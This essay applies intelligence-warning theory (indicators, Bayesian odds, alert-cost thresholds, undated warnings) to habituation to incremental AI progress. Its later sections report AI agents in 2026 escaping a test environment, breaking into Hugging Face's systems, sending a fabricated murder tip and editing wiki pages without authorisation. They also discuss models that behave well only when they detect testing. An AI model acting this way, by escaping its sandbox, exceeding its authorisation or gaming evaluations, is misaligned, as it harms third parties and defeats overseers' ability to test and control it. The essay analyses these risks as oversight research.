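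A bluff is harder than an exercise to tell from preparations for attack, because a government that wants to frighten its neighbour needs the threat to look real. So it may move supplies and call up reservists, as Moscow did in July 1968 while it was still negotiating. These steps can show that an army is able to fight at short notice, but that may be all anyone can know until its government decides whether to attack.

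### Cheap reassurance

The same test applies to signs that an army is standing down. Before attacking on 5 June 1967, Israel sent several thousand soldiers on leave for the weekend, and its defence minister publicly said the country would rely on diplomacy for the present. Grabo's CIA article on timing describes the leave as one part of a careful deception. Israel gave up almost nothing by granting it and could fight without those men. Egypt's release of 20,000 reservists in 1973 was similar, as was Russia's announcement on 15 February 2022 that some units were returning to base.

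An army has really stood down when it has done something that would take weeks to reverse, such as disbanding the supply units, returning the lorries or moving the tanks back to bases hundreds of kilometres away. In August 1968 the garrison left Czechoslovakia, but supplies kept moving and more Soviet troops deployed into Poland during the first half of the month.

Watchers can also be falsely reassured by not seeing a sign they expect, when the attack doesn't require it. Egyptian doctrine, borrowed from the Soviet Union, called for heavy air strikes on enemy airfields at the start of a war, so Zeira watched Egyptian airfields for preparations. Egypt had decided that it would lose too many aircraft in such strikes and planned to begin with a ground assault. A list of indicators assumes a particular plan of attack, so someone has to check regularly whether the adversary could attack some other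 way.

### Adding one sign to another

Of the 5,040 mobilizations on the border, 90 precede an attack and 4,950 are exercises, so the odds of attack are 1 to 55. Suppose a sign appears before 60% of attacks and in 2% of exercises. It will appear before 54 attacks and in 99 exercises, so when a watcher sees it, the chance of attack is 54 in 153, or about 35%. This is slightly higher than the chance of attack after any mobilization when the neighbour rarely exercised. If the watcher looks carefully and doesn't find the sign, the chance falls to about 0.7%.

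Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The ratio is 30 (60% divided by 2%), so odds of 1 to 55 become 30 to 55. A second sign with the same rates, independent of the first, would multiply the odds by 30 again and raise the chance of attack to about 94%.

Military signs are seldom independent. An army that rehearses its supply system is likely to send forward both ammunition and medical stores, so an analyst who has seen the ammunition should not be very surprised to see the medical stores. Suppose that when one of these signs is present, the other is also present in half of exercises and 80% of attacks. The second sign then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, and raises the chance of attack from 35% to about 47%. If the two always appeared together, seeing both would mean no more than seeing one. The same caution applies to several reports that trace back to a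 single source.

Analysts can make the opposite mistake by explaining each sign away separately, as Israeli officials did on the night before 7 October 2023. If five signs each have a 30% chance of appearing for harmless reasons, and those reasons are unrelated, the chance that all five appear on one night is about 0.2%. If a single harmless cause, such as fear of an Israeli strike, would produce all five, the chance could be as high as 30%. The analysts needed to ask how many separate coincidences the harmless explanation required.

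A long checklist of warning signs also produces false alarms. An office that watches for 20 independent signs, each present in 2% of exercises, will find at least one in about a third of exercises. If it reports only the signs it finds, its readers will soon tire of its reports, so it should also list the signs it looked for and did not see.

An attacker who learns which sign the watchers rely on can make it less informative by including it in more exercises, as it did with mobilization. If the neighbour includes the sign in 20% of its exercises instead of 2%, seeing it implies only about a 5% chance of attack. Requisitioning lorries for more exercises is expensive, but adding radio silence is easy. The watchers therefore have reason to rely more on the lorries and to keep the other signs on their list secret.

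### When a small chance justifies an alert

Most governments would act on a 35% chance of attack and few on a 1.8% chance, but failing to act on the smaller chance can be a mistake. Let *p* be the chance of attack, *C* the cost of an alert and *L* the loss that the alert would prevent if the attack came. A government that does nothing has an expected avoidable loss of *pL*, and one that alerts incurs *C* whether or not the attack comes, so alerting is better when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

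Suppose an alert costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of losses, so that *C*/*L* is 1%. A 1.8% chance of attack then justifies an alert. Alerting for all 5,040 mobilizations would cost about $50 billion and prevent $90 billion of losses, even though 55 of every 56 alerts would be false alarms. An analyst who lowers his estimate from 31% to 1.8% because exercises have become common has reasoned correctly, but a minister would be wrong to do nothing because of the lower estimate.

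The government can do better with a sign that helps distinguish an attack from an exercise. If it alerts only when it sees the sign, 153 alerts cost it about $1.5 billion and prevent $54 billion of losses. It misses 36 attacks but still ends up about $13 billion better off than if it alerted every time. When the sign is missing, the chance of attack is 0.7%, below the 1% threshold for alerting, so not alerting is the better choice on average.

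The hard part is estimating *C* and *L*. An alert prevents only part of the loss from an attack, sometimes a small part. The cost includes more than reservists' pay. Israel risked exposing an intelligence source in 2023, and Ukraine lost investment in early 2022. If false alarms make people slower to respond to the next warning, that is also part of the cost.

In a tense border region, an alert may also provoke the attack it is meant to guard against. Suppose it has a 1 in 200 chance of doing so, and the resulting war would cost $2 billion even with forces on alert. That adds $10 million to the expected cost of each alert and raises the threshold to 2%, so a 1.8% chance of attack no longer justifies an alert.

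Israel's deputy chief of staff applied the same rule informally on 5 October 1973, when he weighed the shame of an unnecessary call-up against the disaster of a missed attack. Officials often resist such reasoning, according to Davis (2003), a veteran CIA analyst writing for the agency's Sherman Kent Center. They remember false warnings and worry about what else the money could have bought. He compares them to a homeowner who has to pay for locks and lights without knowing whether a burglar will ever come, and whose own household may ridicule him for it.

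### Keeping an old baseline in view

The experiments on slow change suggest that analysts should compare present activity with both last month and a fixed point in the past. Taiwan counted 2,264 Chinese aircraft in the first ten months of 2026, which looks low compared with 2025 but is about six times the total for all of 2020. Including such a comparison in every report takes very little effort.

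If the neighbour has permanently enlarged its forces, every month will look alarming beside a fixed baseline, and readers will learn to skip the comparison. An office needs both the old baseline, which is best for judging how much an adversary could now do without further preparation, and last month's figures, which are better for spotting a sudden change.

### Cheaper steps before a full alert

A government that can choose only between doing nothing and calling up its reserves will usually do nothing. Suppose it can also spend $1 million to recall officers from leave and move some ammunition forward, which would prevent $300 million of the $1 billion loss. This is worth doing whenever the chance of attack is above about 0.3%, as it is during every exercise on the border, even those without the extra sign. A full alert would cost another $9 million and prevent the remaining $700 million,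 so it is worth ordering when the chance is above about 1.3%.

Elazar took a step of this kind when he sent tanks to the Golan starting on 26 September 1973, and Taiwan does so when it uses missile crews instead of fighters.

Small steps can also make commanders feel they have acted. In the early hours of 7 October 2023, Israeli officers sent up drones and moved about a dozen men to the border, a response suited to the raid they expected. Each step therefore needs a stated trigger for the next one. Units also get used to low-level alerts that never end. If a state keeps its forces permanently at the middle level of alert, that level becomes the new baseline, and the only higher step left is full mobilization.

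### Forces that do not depend on the forecast

Davis argues that warning should aim to limit damage rather than to predict correctly. He writes that if an enemy can achieve surprise despite good intelligence, the defence must prepare "to succeed despite surprise". He cites scholars who think a government well prepared for an attack it did not foresee will suffer less than one that foresaw the attack but was unprepared.

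Defences that are always in place, such as mines, shelters, dispersed aircraft and troops who live near their positions, are the most dependable remedy against desensitization because they work even if everyone has stopped paying attention. But they are expensive, and Israel relied on warning because it could not afford a large enough standing army. Tanks kept ready at the border may also look to the neighbour like preparations for attack and shorten its warning time. Shelters and minefields have less of this drawback.

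Strategic warning is still necessary because someone has to decide which danger to prepare for. Preparation makes that warning useful earlier, when there is still time to build something.

### Warning without a date

Grabo thought that the evidence of an attack gets worse as the day approaches. The movements that analysts can see best, of divisions and supplies, happen weeks or months ahead. The last steps are mostly staff conferences, the issue of ammunition to units and the final orders, which are easy to hide, and the last days can even look like a lull. People often assume that the evidence improves, and an American national estimate of 1966 went so far as to say that intelligence was unlikely to warn of a probable Soviet attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all. A later American estimate accepted that the evidence gets worse and concluded that final warning of an attack could depend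 largely on chance.

Reported attack dates are unreliable even when the source is excellent. Grabo cites a study by Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, of 162 operations with a planned date. About 51% went ahead on time, 44% were late and 5% were early, mostly because of the weather or unfinished preparations. The Germans postponed their attack on Verdun in 1916 nine times. So if a spy reports the planned date of a real attack, there is close to an even chance that nothing will happen that day. An analyst who was 80% sure of his spy should still be about 64% sure after one such date passes without an attack.

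Whaley also found that the more false alerts there had been, the more often the eventual attack came as a surprise. Hitler is said to have postponed his 1940 western offensive 29 times. The German officer who warned the Dutch also told them of the postponements, but they still ignored his final warning. Belgium, which had also received repeated warnings, put its forces on general alert. In the year before the Korean War, US intelligence received about one report a month giving a date for a North Korean attack. The report for June 1950 was as doubtful as the rest, and Grabo sees no reason it should have carried more weight. North Korean or Soviet intelligence may have planted some or all of the reports.

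The Laos forecasts of 1969–70 show what happens when readers treat a warning as a dated prediction. On the Plain of Jars, government forces gained ground in the rainy season and the North Vietnamese took it back in the dry months from November to May. The troops who moved early in the autumn of 1969 included much of a division that had not fought there before. From the first week of October, the American Watch Report, a weekly warning bulletin, forecast a major offensive, at first without reservation and in later weeks on the condition that the North Vietnamese first solve their supply problems.

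After eight weeks, readers began to doubt the forecast, and the analysts dropped it until preparations intensified in mid-January. The offensive came in mid-February, four months after the troops had started to gather. The delay did not surprise people who knew the region, because the North Vietnamese rehearsed each operation in detail and were nearly always slow to attack.

The readers had much less reason for doubt than they thought. Suppose they had been 90% sure in October that an offensive would come during the dry season, and thought it equally likely to start in any of the season's 30 weeks. By the end of November, only four of those weeks had passed, so their confidence should have fallen only to about 89%.

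Grabo recommends telling leaders whether the enemy is preparing to attack, since analysts have a good chance of getting that right. They can say with somewhat less confidence whether the preparations are complete, with less again when they will be, and with the least confidence when the attack will come. Japanese intelligence followed roughly this order in 1945. It watched Soviet forces gather in the Far East for seven months, expected an attack, and judged that the Soviets would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came on the night of 8–9 August. The Japanese had no immediate warning, but their army in Manchuria was almost certainly on high alert.

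When the North Vietnamese again gathered near the Plain of Jars in the autumn of 1971, American analysts forecast a major attack but mostly avoided calling it imminent. The attack came in mid-December, with almost no tactical warning. The forecast was correct, but government forces lost the whole plain within days.

A warning without a date has drawbacks too. Nobody can prove it wrong, so it is safe for the analyst to issue and easy for the leader to put aside. It can also stay in force for so long that people stop noticing it. Analysts can limit these problems by giving a probability and naming the events that would change it. In 1969 they could have told their readers that the forecast would stand until the new division left the area, so that readers could judge it by the division's presence and not by how much time had passed.

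### Agreeing on the trigger beforehand

Even a good warning may lead to no action if nobody has decided how to respond to it. Copple describes a meeting at which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more strongly than at the start. She concludes that military plans should not wait for unambiguous warning and should set out steps to take on ambiguous evidence. Her argument is sound but incomplete, because she gives no threshold for acting, and any decision to act must also take into account the burden of an alert.

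Davis wants the officials who would order protective measures to help analysts choose which threats to watch and to follow the trends with them. He bases this on the attacks of 11 September 2001. By his reading of the public record, analysts had warned that a major al-Qaeda attack in the United States was increasingly likely, and officials believed the warning but did not take protective measures to match it. However, an analyst who works with a minister every day may start to share the minister's wish for a year without a crisis.

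If a government agrees to raise an alert whenever certain signs appear, it can no longer keep putting off the decision in the hope of better evidence. But an adversary who learns the signs can then trigger costly alerts whenever it likes, which is one reason to begin with cheap steps.

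## Whether incremental AI progress dulls observers

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now release a new model every few weeks, each slightly more capable than the last, and no catastrophe has followed. Some researchers worry that observers, including officials, journalists and the companies' own staff, will get used to these releases, as analysts get used to a neighbouring country's military exercises, and will stop asking what the small improvements add up to.

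### Small steps and their sum

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into an index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so a few of these changes may not be real.

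The table lists models that took the lead between August 2025 and April 2026. The last column gives the range in which each model's true score probably lies.

| Model | Released | Score | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.5 | 147.4–157.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 |
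| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |

Each new leader's score lies inside the previous leader's range, so a cautious reader could have concluded at every release that nothing had clearly changed. But the ranges for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released eight months apart, do not overlap. A reader who compares each model only with the previous one misses the change, as did the volunteers who watched a scene slowly turn.

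METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated this time horizon at about an hour for a leading model from February 2025 and more than five hours for one released nine months later. It has since lowered some recent estimates by up to a fifth, and in May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

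Researchers respond to such limits by writing harder tests. Epoch AI began tracking 22 more benchmarks in June and early July 2026 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In MirrorCode, one of the newest, a model works alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild an existing program, and the best model scores 56%. Anyone who follows only the percentages will see a middling result, even though GPT-4 could seldom manage tasks longer than a few minutes.

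OpenAI also rates how much danger its models could pose in certain areas, including hacking. In February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, it treated a model as "High" in hacking at launch for the first time. Seven months later, on 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical". Roughly, High means that a model could make existing kinds of attack much easier, and Critical means that it could make new kinds possible. Critical is the highest level, so later gains in hacking ability will not change the rating.

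The public also sees only part of the series, because developers have unreleased models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, studying internal data, and published their findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI help with research, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration.

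In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi concedes that anyone looking only at released models could argue the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Taiwan's daily reports had a similar gap in autumn 2026.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That month OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in pace, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Both results could be right, since they concern different companies, but redacted figures from one company are weak evidence about the whole industry.

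### What a quiet release proves

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had documented damage to the seals in the booster rockets. Because the shuttles returned safely, managers took each flight as further evidence of safety, and eventually anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers argued against launching in the cold but were overruled. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a practice that breaks safety norms comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed it.

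Barkett and colleagues see the same false assurance when a model passes its tests and goes into use without incident. People then treat the release as proof that the model and the tests were sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time.

If the chance that a release leads to a disaster starts at 0.1% and grows by a quarter with each new leading model, the 17th release carries a chance of about 3.6%, some 35 times that of the first. Yet the chance that all 17 pass without a disaster is about 84%, so a clean record is the most likely outcome even when the danger is rising fast. If the danger begins only at a level of ability that no model has reached, a clean record is no evidence about it.

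Warnings that came to nothing may also have dulled observers. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam, fake news and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since cited GPT-2 as an example of a developer raising a false alarm. But OpenAI had said in February that it was unsure of its decision and was partly testing how to publish such work responsibly. People now use much better models for the things it feared, so its warning was probably just early.

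More recent alarms concern capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Developers now sometimes add them because they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" rating of February 2026 was also a precaution.

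If a developer acts whenever it sees a 20% chance that a model has the ability, as many as four in five of its announcements may concern models that lack it. This can still be the right policy, because safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. But outsiders seldom learn whether the precaution was needed, since if no harm occurs, either the safeguards worked or there was nothing to guard against. Astra was an exception. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and 25 days later it said the model had.

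### Drift or correction

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor, a news site, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A developer may revise such a policy because it has learned something or because its standards have slipped. Barkett and colleagues admit that revised policies are consistent with both explanations, and that "consistency is not proof". They suggest a partial test. Revisions should follow new information about safety if developers are learning. If standards are slipping, revisions should follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive.

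By this test the February revision looks more like drift, because the new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is rather than on what its models can do. A defender could reply that a developer that stops alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one. The new policy also required Anthropic to publish risk reports, which outsiders could criticise. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a staff survey it relied on was too small and poorly framed to be much use. A company that wanted only to loosen its rules would have had little reason to invite such a review.

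Anthropic will soon provide better evidence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the company has already crossed its policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, according to thezvi. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own assessment within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic rewrites the threshold just after its models pass it, without new safety information to justify the change, the case for drift will be much stronger.

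### The reaction to the incidents of 2026

Observers who had stopped paying attention would have reacted little to the events of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety work.

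In September OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had also withheld its newest model over safety concerns.

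On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and two senators from opposing parties introduced a bill on accountability for AI agents. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* lists these official steps as an overreaction, which would still be evidence against dulling.

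Some responses were modest. OpenAI's products kept running throughout the September pause, and its research chief said the company would not take itself "far off the frontier". If OpenAI pauses after every incident and resumes within two weeks, people may start to treat a pause as routine maintenance.

Pollsters found widespread concern about AI that autumn. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. But in a poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking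 secure systems. The two survival figures probably differ because of the wording, since people can be concerned about something they think unlikely.

A single poll cannot show whether concern is rising or fading. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rise in September. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that many people building AI feared it could threaten human survival before the end of the decade. *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*, a news report from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, said his post had about 171 million views in under a week, though a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

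All these measures followed dramatic events, and steady gains have attracted less notice. TIME reported that after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, many mainstream news sites did not mention it for weeks, and several ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. It argued that progress had become invisible to most people, partly because models were improving at questions that few people ask. In November 2026, METR published its Anthropic findings while election news dominated coverage. Mother Jones gave one sentence to a claim that an Anthropic mathematician had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The claim was only hours old and unconfirmed, but it would once have had its own story.

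The public seems alert to AI incidents but may still be dulled to AI progress. This pattern matches the laboratory work on habituation to weak, frequent stimuli.

People who follow the measurements closely have become more alarmed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in the autumn that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, now looked likely in 2027 after all. Some former sceptics have partly changed their minds. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, thezvi writes, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These observers had underestimated the pace, but they corrected themselves when they saw the data. They are also a small community in which many people know each other, and most of its members still think the extreme dangers are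 years rather than months away.

### Reasons to discount the alarm

AI Central argues that each incident "deflated" on inspection. One agent had sent a fabricated tip about a murder to a website, where a spam filter caught it, and others had edited Wikimedia pages without changing anything the public could see. Israeli officers dismissed the signs from Gaza one by one in the same way in October 2023. But most of the AI incidents, viewed together, involve agents doing things nobody had authorised, which suggests a shared cause. AI Central makes a stronger point when it complains that nobody reports how often agents work without trouble, since an incident count means little without that figure.

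The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) recommends prudence and attributes the incidents mainly to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can fix. This is reassuring about any one incident, but less so about companies that had every reason to apply those practices and did not.

The people giving the warnings also have a credibility problem. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a reporter described an "AI-weary world" wondering what the companies had to gain. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that independent experts are just as worried. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in Amodei's case from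 2013. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are marketing, but it also means that some people have heard them for 13 years without seeing a disaster, which is how a cry-wolf effect develops.

### How AI progress differs from a feint

AI companies release models every few weeks to earn money and keep up with competitors. Nobody has shown that any of them does so to lull the public, as a state might repeat an exercise to dull its neighbour's vigilance, and some of their leaders spent the autumn of 2026 telling people to worry. Observers therefore have less need to look for a hidden decision behind AI releases than behind repeated exercises.

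The models themselves may be an exception. Barkett and colleagues write that AI systems have often done well on tests while behaving in worrying ways the tests were not designed to detect. If a model behaved well only when it could tell it was being tested, its clean record would mislead the testers much as a harmless exercise misleads a neighbour.

An army that goes home after an exercise is about as strong as it was before, so last year's harmless exercise remains a fair guide to this year's. AI gains accumulate as developers build each model on what they learned from the last, so the harmless record of 2023 concerns much weaker systems than those of 2026. A watcher on the hypothetical border who discounted a familiar sign reasoned correctly, but discounting a new model because previous ones did no great harm is a different and weaker argument.

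Some of the feared harms from AI have no equivalent of the day when an attack follows a feint and the defender learns that he was wrong. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harms that build up through everyday use without any single event clearly breaking a rule. The paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that this is happening. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. They cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares such a process to the boiling frog.

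If these writers are right, becoming desensitized to AI progress would be more dangerous than becoming desensitized to warnings on a border, because no attack would show observers their mistake. But their accounts are hard to test, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### The argument for gradual release

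AI developers have a case for releasing their systems to the public in small steps. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place, and lets developers make mistakes while the stakes are low. The incidents of 2026 partly support him. The agents did limited damage, and OpenAI then repaired weaknesses that it might otherwise have found later, with stronger models.

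One reply is that society can adapt to a danger by building defences or by ceasing to notice it, and both look calm from outside. The time between advances also matters. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that an agent had reached non-public files, according to AI Central. That is longer than a leading model typically stays in the lead, so a government could still be learning about one model's behaviour after its successor had been replaced.

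Gradual release also helps less if the public never sees the strongest models. METR found that Anthropic had not released the systems behind its acceleration, so the public is adapting to weaker ones.

Barkett and colleagues accept staged release only if the developer has to produce evidence, before each new stage, that the model is safe. A developer that goes ahead unless someone proves harm puts the burden of proof on those who object, as NASA did before the Challenger launch in 1986.

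A company that developed a far stronger model in secret and then released it would get everyone's attention, but nobody would have had time to prepare. Gradual release gives people time to prepare but makes them somewhat less alert, so its value depends on whether anyone uses that time to build defences.

### Which remedies carry over

Observers of AI can use a fixed baseline. When a company announces that its model beats the previous one by two points, reporters can also ask how it compares with the best model of two years ago. Epoch AI's index allows such comparisons, although old scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds new tests.

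Benchmark gains are poor indicators for telling an unusual advance from a routine one, because every new leading model shows them. Better indicators would be the share of research progress that comes from AI itself and how often AI agents exceed their instructions. Developers hold most of that information, much as an army running an exercise knows its purpose best.

Inspection could therefore help, though it has the same weaknesses as under the Vienna Document. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic could redact much of what they report. While working on METR's November report, one researcher received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who do not need a developer's cooperation or money. Their model is the US National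 Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. They also propose anonymous, no-fault incident reports like those that pilots file. If developers also published how many tasks their agents complete, these reports would partly answer AI Central's complaint.

Thresholds work best when a developer sets both the threshold and the response before it has a model that might cross the threshold, and explains any change to either. Small steps are also useful, because under the alert-cost rule an 11-day pause is justified at a much lower chance of disaster than a halt to all development. Stronger defences for power grids, hospitals and widely used software would help even if everyone misjudged the next model.

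Forecasters should be careful with dates. If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, many people will record a false alarm, as readers did with the forecasts for Laos in 1969, even if the forecasters thought 2028 almost as likely. Forecasters would do better to name events that would change their estimates, such as AI systems making the most important contributions to training new models without human help. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI systems could not yet do this in October 2026.
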